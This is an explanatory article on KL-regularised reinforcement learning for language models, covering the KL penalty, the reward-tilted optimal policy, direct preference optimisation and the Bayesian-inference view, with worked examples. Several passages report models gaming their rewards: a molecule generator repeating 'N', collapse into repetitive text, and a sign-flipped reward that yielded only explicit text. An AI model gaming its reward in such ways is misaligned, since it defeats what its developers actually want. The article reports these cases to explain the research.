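# KL-regularised reinforcement learning and generative models of behaviour

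## What are a reference policy and a KL penalty?

KL-regularised reinforcement learning fine-tunes a machine-learning model, most often a language model, to earn a high reward while its behaviour stays close to that of a second, fixed model called the reference policy. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The reference policy is usually a model first trained to reproduce human text, so the fine-tuned model can be described either as an agent that pursues reward or as a modified predictor of text. Several arguments about the safety of such systems depend on how accurate the second description is.

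### Generative models and policies

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Sampling one, appending it and repeating the step produces a whole answer, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens:

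π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A generative model is trained to reproduce the distribution of its data. Pretraining turns a language model into one by adjusting its parameters to raise the log-probability of each next token in a very large body of text. If a tenth of the documents with a certain opening continue with a joke, a good generative model given that opening will continue with a joke about a tenth of the time.

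In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the term to sequence-generating models in *Sequence Tutor*, treating the tokens produced so far as the situation and the next token as the action. One can also treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action.

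The same network can be described as a generative model or as a policy, but we judge it by a different standard in each case. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) write in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a generative model is supposed to capture a diverse distribution of samples, while a policy is supposed to choose the best action. For example, if jokes earn the most reward, the best policy always tells a joke.

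### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) argues that language models need further training because predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and its training method became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

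Developers start with a pretrained model and apply supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example answers that people wrote. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well.

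During this last stage the developers keep two versions of the language model: the trained policy, π, which changes with every update, and the reference policy, π₀, a frozen copy usually taken before reinforcement learning began. InstructGPT's reference was the supervised fine-tuned model. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes InstructGPT's penalty as a term added at each token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model, though developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The choice of reference matters for later arguments because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, and a supervised fine-tuned reference already differs from a plain model of human text.

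### KL divergence and its two directions

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over samples from P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it "KL distance", partly because swapping P and Q can change its value.

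Suppose the reference model answers a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the trained policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. Averaging over the trained policy's answers gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Averaging over the reference's answers gives

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

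The gap widens as the policy becomes more one-sided. At 99% "yes" the two figures are 0.637 and 1.614. At 100% the first reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, while the second is infinite, because the reference gives "no" a probability of one half and the policy gives it zero.

The usual penalty uses the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's samples. It penalises the policy lightly for dropping part of the reference's behaviour and heavily for adopting behaviour that the reference almost never shows. The policy in the example dropped half of the reference's behaviour, and its reverse KL was 0.693 nats. A policy that always gives an answer to which the reference assigns a probability of one in a million has a reverse KL of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. If the reference assigns that answer zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

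The forward KL averages over samples from the target instead. Supervised fine-tuning minimises this direction, with the training data as the target. Lambert shows that the forward KL from the data to the model equals the usual next-token loss plus a term that depends only on the data, so the same parameters minimise both. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that occurs in the data. The reverse KL penalty in reinforcement learning mainly penalises a model for giving probability to outputs that the reference policy makes very unlikely.

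### From single tokens to whole answers

The number of possible answers to a prompt is astronomically large, so nobody can compute the sum in the definition directly. The product rule for token probabilities gives a way round this. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Write sₜ for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. Averaging over answers from π then gives

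KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) ) ].

The KL divergence over a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, with answers sampled from the trained policy.

A two-token example illustrates the rule. The reference chooses A or B with equal probability at both positions. The policy chooses A with probability 0.9 at the first position. At the second, it does the same if the first token was A, and matches the reference if it was B. The first token contributes 0.368 nats to the KL divergence. The second contributes 0.368 nats after A and nothing after B, which averages 0.331 nats because the first token is A 90% of the time. The total is 0.699 nats, which matches a direct calculation over the four possible answers.

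In practice, a training program estimates the divergence by sampling an answer, adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and subtracting the reference's total from the policy's. A single estimate can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. In the example, the answer "A, B" has probability 0.09 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference, so the log-ratio is −1.02.

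Each token's contribution adds to the total KL divergence, so the total grows with the length of the answer. A policy that diverges from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token accumulates 10 nats over a thousand tokens. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or for the whole answer.

### The objective

KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

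J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and both terms are averages over prompts. The first term is the reward that the policy earns on average. The second is the charge for departing from the reference, and β, the penalty strength, sets the price in units of reward per nat. The meaning of a given β thus depends on the scale of the reward: doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

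In the earlier yes/no example, "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. The table gives the objective's value for four policies at three penalty strengths.

| Probability of "yes" | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective, β = 10 | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.082 | −0.12 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
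| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 | −2.78 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.693 | −5.93 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 10, the reference policy scores best of the four. At β = 1, a moderate shift towards "yes" scores best, and at β = 0.1, the policy that always answers "yes" does. A very large β keeps the policy very close to the reference, whatever the rewards. As β approaches zero, the objective approaches plain reward maximisation, and the best policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward answers. Between these extremes, the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β.

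One can fold the penalty into the reward. The training algorithm then maximises the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

This reward is unusual because it depends on the policy being trained. The more probable the policy makes an answer, relative to the reference policy, the lower the reward for that answer.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates its use on language models. KL-control, a branch of control theory dating back to Todorov's work in 2007, studies agents that maximise reward while staying near a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to neural networks that generate sequences and called the method "conservative fine-tuning". They first trained a recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. They kept a frozen copy as the prior policy and trained a second copy on rewards for following rules of music theory,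 such as staying in key and repeating motifs. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts the KL divergence. Multiplying through by c gives the formula above, with c in place of β.

They used the penalty because they didn't fully trust either the original network or the rules. The original network produced wandering, repetitive music, and the rules didn't fully describe good music. With one of their KL-based algorithms, the share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3% to 0.02%, and the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 5.9% to 73.8%. A comparison network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The original network assigned the comparison network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what choosing at random among the 38 available actions would give.

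In a second experiment, on strings of characters that encode molecules, the researchers saw that the model could exploit the reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or by producing long chains of carbon. They added further penalties to the reward function to prevent this.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to learning from human judgments. They used the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those choices. They scaled its rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs, which makes β easy to interpret. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats offsets one standard deviation of reward.

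Ziegler and colleagues used the KL term to encourage variety in the outputs and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the term was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. When they trained a policy on an automatic sentiment score without the penalty, two separate continuations of one passage were the same string of nonsense, with "These" and "easily" three times each. A policy trained with a bonus for randomness instead of the penalty also produced gibberish, so the fluency came from staying close to a model of real text.

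The same β could lead to quite different divergences in runs that differed only in their random seed, which made the results hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary. At each step a controller computes the relative error, (KL − target) / target, limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the error of 0.5 is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the measured divergence is 9 nats, β falls by 1%. β keeps changing until the divergence settles near the target. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of 24 tokens, so the policy could diverge from the reference by roughly 0.25 to 0.4 nats per token. For summarisation the researchers kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles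 and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that PPO already had a variant that doubled or halved β around a target, and that later practice returned to a small fixed β or to none.

Labellers preferred continuations from the model fine-tuned on 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. In one failed run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the KL penalty's pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce only such text, even from innocent prompts. The penalty kept the output fluent but did not correct the reward.

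## Which policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty?

For any given reward, reference policy and positive β, exactly one policy maximises the objective. Its probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. This policy, written π*, is the tilted distribution, which Lambert calls the "reward-tilted reference".

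### Deriving the optimum

Suppose the policy is free to use any distribution over answers for each prompt. Then the best policy overall is the one that does best on every prompt separately, so we can fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y and r(y) for its reward. The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

The reward r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β). Writing it that way brings everything under one logarithm:

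J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The sum now has the form of a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets do not add up to one. Call their total Z:

Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing each term by Z produces a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The term in square brackets is therefore Z · π*(y). Substituting this and taking Z out of the sum gives

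J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximiser and the objective's maximum value is β · ln Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation in full and traces the result to earlier work. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the exact identity for every policy and calls the solution classical.

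The identity means that raising J is the same as bringing π closer to π*, so reward maximisation becomes distribution matching. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior. Lambert points out that the identity does not apply to reinforcement learning without the KL penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so C has the highest reward and the lowest probability.

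At β = 1 the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.201, which sum to Z = 1.689. Dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution, about 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The next table compares this distribution with three other policies at the same β.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective J | KL from π* (nats) |
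|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.204 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.823 | 0.299 | 0.524 | 0 |
| Always B | 1.000 | 1.238 | −0.238 | 0.762 |
| Always C | 3.000 | 4.605 | −1.605 | 2.129 |

The policy that always gives answer C earns the most reward but has the lowest objective, because putting all the probability on an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a hundred incurs a KL penalty of 4.6 nats. In every row the last two columns add up to 0.524, which is β · ln Z, because with β = 1 a policy's shortfall from the maximum is exactly its KL divergence from π*.

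For other values of β, the shortfall is β times that divergence. When β is small, a policy can score close to the maximum and still be far from the tilted distribution π*. At β = 0.01, a policy 5 nats away from π* scores only 0.05 units of reward below the maximum. A good score is then weak evidence that the policy resembles π*, and how close real training comes has to be measured.

The identity uses the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), so if a network cannot represent π* exactly, the objective penalises it only lightly for leaving out some of the answers that π* would give.

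### How the tilt changes the odds

Lowering β moves probability from the common answers to the highly rewarded one.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.21 |

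The pattern is easiest to see in the odds between two answers, because Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

A reward gap of Δ multiplies the reference odds by exp(Δ/β). The reference odds of C against A are 1 to 70, and C's reward is higher by 3. This gap multiplies the odds by 1.8 at β = 5, by 20 at β = 1 and by 403 at β = 0.5. The two answers become equally likely at β = 3/ln 70, or about 0.71. The optimum depends only on reward gaps, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

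The optimal policy keeps the reference odds between answers with equal rewards, so it neither narrows the choice among them nor evens it out. If A were two answers with reference probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, both with reward 0, their odds would stay at six to one for any β.

Some fine-tuning methods lack this property. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, analyse a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has a correct sample solution in its prompt. With a KL penalty added, the optimum is again a tilted version of the starting model, but the tilt depends on how much more likely an answer becomes when the prompt includes a sample solution, averaged over sample solutions. Common solutions tend to resemble the samples, so their probability can rise relative to that of rarer solutions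 that are just as correct.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrated this with 100 possible actions in four equal blocks, two of which earned the same reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each sample against others for the same prompt, covered both rewarded blocks at every positive β. Self-distillation collapsed onto the block that the starting distribution slightly favoured, whatever the value of β. In this small example, the difference comes from the two methods' optima rather than from imperfect training.

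Exact ties are common when a checker marks answers right or wrong, but a learned reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, and a small β magnifies small differences. At the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, a reward gap of 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation on their scale, multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 28. The optimal policy makes this shift even if the gap is only noise in the reward model.

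The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a finite factor, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. An answer with a tiny probability can rise, but only by a limited factor. If all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, then Z is at least 1, so no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β). In the example at β = 0.5, this limit is 403, and C's probability grows by a factor of 59.

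The growth factor also affects how hard the optimum is to find. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) reports a lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved in 2025. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to reach a near-optimal policy grows at least in proportion to the smaller of exp(R/β) and the largest factor by which π* raises any answer's probability. A good answer that the reference almost never produces may therefore take very many samples to find, even if it has a high probability under π*.

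A very large β makes every multiplier nearly 1. A very small β gives nearly all the probability to the highest-reward answer among those the reference supports, and if several answers tie, they share it in proportion to their reference probabilities. In the example at β = 0.1, answer C has all but about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the probability.

When β is zero, any policy that produces only top-scoring answers is optimal, however it divides probability among them. Korbak and colleagues call this concentration on top-scoring answers "distribution collapse". They argue that it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible answer, because putting any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the expected reward. Adding the KL penalty changes the objective so that the optimal policy produces varied answers.

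### Soft values and the next token

The tilt applies to whole answers. To turn it into a rule for choosing tokens, we need a way to score an unfinished answer. Let s be a partial answer and suppose that rewards arrive only at the end. The soft value of s is

V(s) = β · ln E[ exp(r(y)/β) ],

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy would complete s. A finished answer's soft value is its reward. Before the first token, the soft value is β · ln Z. At any point in between, it is the most that a policy can still achieve in reward minus penalty from there on.

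The next-token rule follows from adding up probabilities. The tilted distribution's probability of an answer that begins with s is the sum of π* over all the finished answers that begin that way, which comes to π₀(s) · exp(V(s)/β) / Z. Dividing the same expression for s followed by token a by the expression for s gives

π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp( (V(s, a) − V(s)) / β ).

The optimal policy thus reweights the reference's probability for each next token by the soft value of the position that token leads to. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for reasoning steps instead of tokens.

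Soft values also obey a recursion. The value of a position depends only on the values one token later:

V(s) = β · ln Σₐ π₀(a | s) · exp( V(s, a) / β ).

One can therefore start with the rewards of finished answers and work backwards. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) uses this kind of backward induction to prove a similar result for training with a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty. In that setting, the token values implied by a target distribution over whole sequences equal the optimal values of the token-by-token problem.

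For example, suppose answer A begins with the token "The", while B and C both begin with "One" and differ at the second token. The reference starts with "One" 30% of the time, and continues from there to C one time in thirty. Its average reward after "One" is 1.07. The soft value is higher because the exponential gives extra weight to C, which is rare but has reward 3. The soft value is 1.08 at β = 5, 1.19 at β = 1 and 1.51 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 3 as β approaches zero. A soft value always lies between the reference's average reward and the best reward it could reach.

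At β = 0.5, the exact rule raises the probability of "One" from 0.30 to 0.90. The table compares the exact rule with two simpler ones. All three treat the second token the same way, because that token completes the answer and its reward is known.

| Score used to tilt the first token | Probability of "One" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Average reward if the reference continues | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
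| Reward earned so far | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A rule that uses only the reward earned so far doesn't change the first token's probabilities, so it leaves answer A at 0.70. Using the reference policy's average future reward gets much closer to the optimum but still doesn't reach it. Zhang analyses token-level methods that use this kind of average. The methods' per-token targets multiply to the whole-answer optimum only if the normalising constants along the way have the same product for every answer. Replacing the averages with soft values makes the targets multiply to that optimum.

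To tilt the first token's probabilities exactly, a policy therefore needs information about every way the answer might end. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for any distribution that scores whole sequences, since an exact next-token probability requires a sum over all possible continuations. A language model avoids the sum by learning to approximate its result. Fine-tuning must likewise build an estimate of future reward into the network's next-token probabilities, because nobody can compute the soft values of long answers directly.

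### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimum can also be run in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · ln Z.

If we know the reference policy and the optimal policy, we can recover the reward of every answer, apart from a constant shared by all answers to a given prompt. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.524, 0.476 and 2.476. Adding β · ln Z = 0.524 to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

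Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used this inversion to build direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose between two options. Under this model, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). People would prefer C to B with probability σ(2), about 88%, and B to A with probability σ(1), about 73%.

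Only the difference in rewards matters, so the term β · ln Z cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. This removes the one quantity in the formula that nobody can compute for long text. Substituting the log-ratios for the rewards gives a loss for each comparison, where people preferred answer y_w to answer y_l:

loss = −ln σ( β · ln[ π(y_w)/π₀(y_w) ] − β · ln[ π(y_l)/π₀(y_l) ] ).

Training raises the preferred answer's log-ratio relative to the rejected answer's. Pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin, have the largest effect. In the researchers' tests, removing this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

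The missing constant does not restrict what DPO can learn. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues group rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt. All rewards in a group imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. If the reference gives every answer nonzero probability, exactly one reward in each group equals β times a policy's log-ratio. It is the reward for which Z = 1.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested its method, DPO, on film reviews, with GPT-2 Large as the model and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory,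 so PPO's lower reward in the film-review test means that it did not reach that optimum.

Other methods start from the same equation. Zhang fits it by least squares, with the model that generated the training data as the reference. Zhang replaces the unknown β · ln Z with the reference's average reward plus β times KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π is the policy in training. The two are equal when π reaches π*. In the example with β = 1, both are then 0.524 (0.320 + 0.204).

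The inversion also works token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that β times a single token's log-ratio equals that token's reward plus the change in soft value it brings. For answer C at β = 0.5, the token "One" contributes 0.548 and the second token 1.488. The intermediate soft values cancel in the sum, leaving 2.036, which is the reward of 3 minus the initial soft value of 0.964. The log-ratios spread credit over the tokens, even though the reward arrives only at the end.

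Comparing unfinished answers needs more care because the log-ratio of a partial answer measures its soft value, which takes possible future reward into account, rather than the reward earned so far. Kim and colleagues point out that the state-dependent term cancels when comparing complete answers to the same prompt, because it reduces to a constant, but doesn't cancel when comparing intermediate steps.

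A reward recovered in this way also supports only limited conclusions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. The same is true of whole answers. For example, a policy that picks A, B or C with equal probability is the exact optimum at β = 1 if the rewards are 0, 0.88 and 4.25. So being able to write a fine-tuned model as a tilted version of its reference is no evidence about how training shaped it. One can, however, test the narrower claim that the model matches the tilt produced by the reward and β used to train it.

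## In what sense is this Bayesian inference?

The tilted distribution has the form of Bayes' rule. The rule starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before the evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. In the tilted distribution, the reference policy is the prior and exp(reward/β) is the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference is the best way to understand KL-regularised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for it.

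### Reward as evidence

A likelihood needs an event. Korbak and colleagues use a device from Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*: an "optimality variable" O, which is 1 if an answer counts as optimal and 0 if it doesn't. At β = 1, its probability for answer y is

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)).

For other penalty strengths, r(y)/β replaces r(y). A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Levine points out that this is a weak restriction, because one can subtract the highest reward from every reward. The tilted distribution depends only on the differences between rewards, so the subtraction does not change it.

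In the earlier three-answer example, subtracting 3 from the rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gives −3, −2 and 0. With β = 1, Bayes' rule then gives the following.

| Answer | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.135 | 0.039 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.12 |

The posterior is the tilted distribution from before. The products sum to 0.084, which is p(O = 1), the probability that an answer drawn from the reference policy counts as optimal.

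Sometimes O has a concrete meaning. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

### The objective as a lower bound

Nobody can compute the posterior over long texts directly. Variational inference is a standard way round this: choose a family of manageable distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior. The search maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound. To derive it, start with the log-probability of the evidence and multiply and divide by the trained policy π:

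ln p(O = 1) = ln Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = ln Σ π(y) · [ exp(r(y)/β) · π₀(y) / π(y) ].

The last expression is the logarithm of an average over π. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

ln p(O = 1) ≥ E[r(y)]/β − KL(π ‖ π₀) = J(π)/β.

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, which equals the KL-regularised objective divided by β. The two sides differ by KL(π ‖ π*), as the earlier identity implies. In the example, the bound for the tilted distribution equals ln p(O = 1) = −2.476, and the bound for the reference policy is lower by the same 0.204 nats as before. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is therefore variational inference. The variational family is the set of distributions that the network can represent, and reinforcement learning is the method used to search it.

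### Distribution collapse and the "Paris" example

Korbak and colleagues use this result to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the objective contains no prior, and training can end in distribution collapse. They draw on experiments in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020). In one, GPT-2 received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Before training, about one in 2,000 of its samples contained the word. After training with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of rewarded samples, the model mentioned Paris as many times as possible, although a second mention added no reward.

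The same thing happened with other rewards. Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 such experiments, with rewards based on single words, word lists and classifiers. The models trained with REINFORCE reached their highest reward early, but they moved very far from GPT-2 and their samples became repetitive. One model rewarded for "very positive" text produced "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality".

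Plain reward maximisation allows this collapse but does not require it. A model that writes ordinary, varied text and always mentions Paris also earns a reward of 1. The two models score the same, so which one emerges depends on the training algorithm. Collapse is unavoidable only when a single answer has the highest reward, which is usually the case with a learned reward model.

A critic could object that if the reward correctly identifies the best answer, the model should give that answer. Korbak and colleagues respond that a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. In translation and question answering, methods that draw on many samples can do better than choosing the most probable output. Other researchers think that if people want variety, the reward should favour it.

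### The cost of conditioning on an event

The "Paris" case also has an exact Bayesian solution, which is to condition the reference on the event that the text contains the word. Let b(y) be 1 if an answer satisfies some requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the reference's probability of satisfying it. The conditioned distribution is

π₀(y | b = 1) = π₀(y) · b(y) / p.

Every answer that satisfies the requirement becomes 1/p times as likely, and every other answer drops to zero. The log-ratio is thus ln(1/p) for every answer that the conditioned model can give, and so is its average:

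KL( π₀(· | b = 1) ‖ π₀ ) = ln(1/p).

Applied to the word frequencies that Khalifa and colleagues measured in GPT-2's samples, the formula gives these costs.

| Required word | Share of GPT-2's samples | Cost of conditioning (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 1 in 143 | 4.96 |
| Canada | 1 in 500 | 6.21 |
| Paris | 1 in 2,000 | 7.60 |
| amusing | 1 in 16,700 | 9.72 |

If a policy always meets the requirement, its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p) plus its KL divergence from the conditioned distribution, where p is the probability that the reference meets the requirement. No such policy can therefore have a divergence from the reference below ln(1/p). For example, suppose a policy always writes one particular sentence about Paris, to which the reference gives a probability of one in a trillion. Its divergence from the reference is 27.6 nats, of which 7.6 come from always mentioning Paris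 and 20 from always using the same sentence.

A KL penalty with a reward of 0 or 1 gives a softer version of conditioning. At β = 1, only 0.14% of texts from the tilted distribution mention Paris. The share rises to 92% at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.05 all but about four texts in a million mention it. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the conditioned reference.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

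Korbak and colleagues divide fine-tuning into two problems, modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing a target distribution that describes the desired behaviour. Inference means trying to sample from that target, either by training a network or by changing how the original model's outputs are sampled. Each step can fail independently. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the target was wrong. When PPO did worse than DPO in the film-review test, the failure was in inference.

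The target can also be defined without exponentiating a reward. If a dialogue system must never swear, the natural target is the reference model conditioned on its output containing no swear words. Khalifa and colleagues developed a more general method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), in which developers state the properties they want the model's output to have. These properties can apply to every text, such as being about sport, or to the output as a whole, such as half of all biographies being about women. GDC's target is the distribution that satisfies these requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

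Khalifa and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which generated biographies of women only 7.4% of the time. To raise this to 50%, the target distribution multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by 12.5, which turns odds of 7.4 to 92.6 into even odds, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.65 nats. The target is also the tilted distribution for a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman and a β of 0.40. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning" in the usual method. GDC instead computes the strength of the tilt from the share that developers specify.

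After finding the target distribution, GDC trains a network to match it. It samples texts, weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the distribution it was sampled from, and raises the samples' log-probabilities in proportion to these weights. This minimises the forward KL divergence. About 36% of the biographies generated by the biography model were about women, well above the original share but short of the target share.

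### The "double dissociation" argument

Korbak and colleagues use GDC to argue that KL-regularised reinforcement learning works because it minimises divergence, not because it maximises reward. They describe a "double dissociation" in which reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation makes the model degenerate, while divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning, as in GDC and ordinary supervised training.

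One of Khalifa and colleagues' comparisons strongly supports the first half. They trained a model with REINFORCE, using each text's unnormalised probability under GDC's target as the reward. This reward contains all the information that GDC uses, but REINFORCE maximises it instead of matching the distribution. In a test with "very positive" text, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting local journalism.

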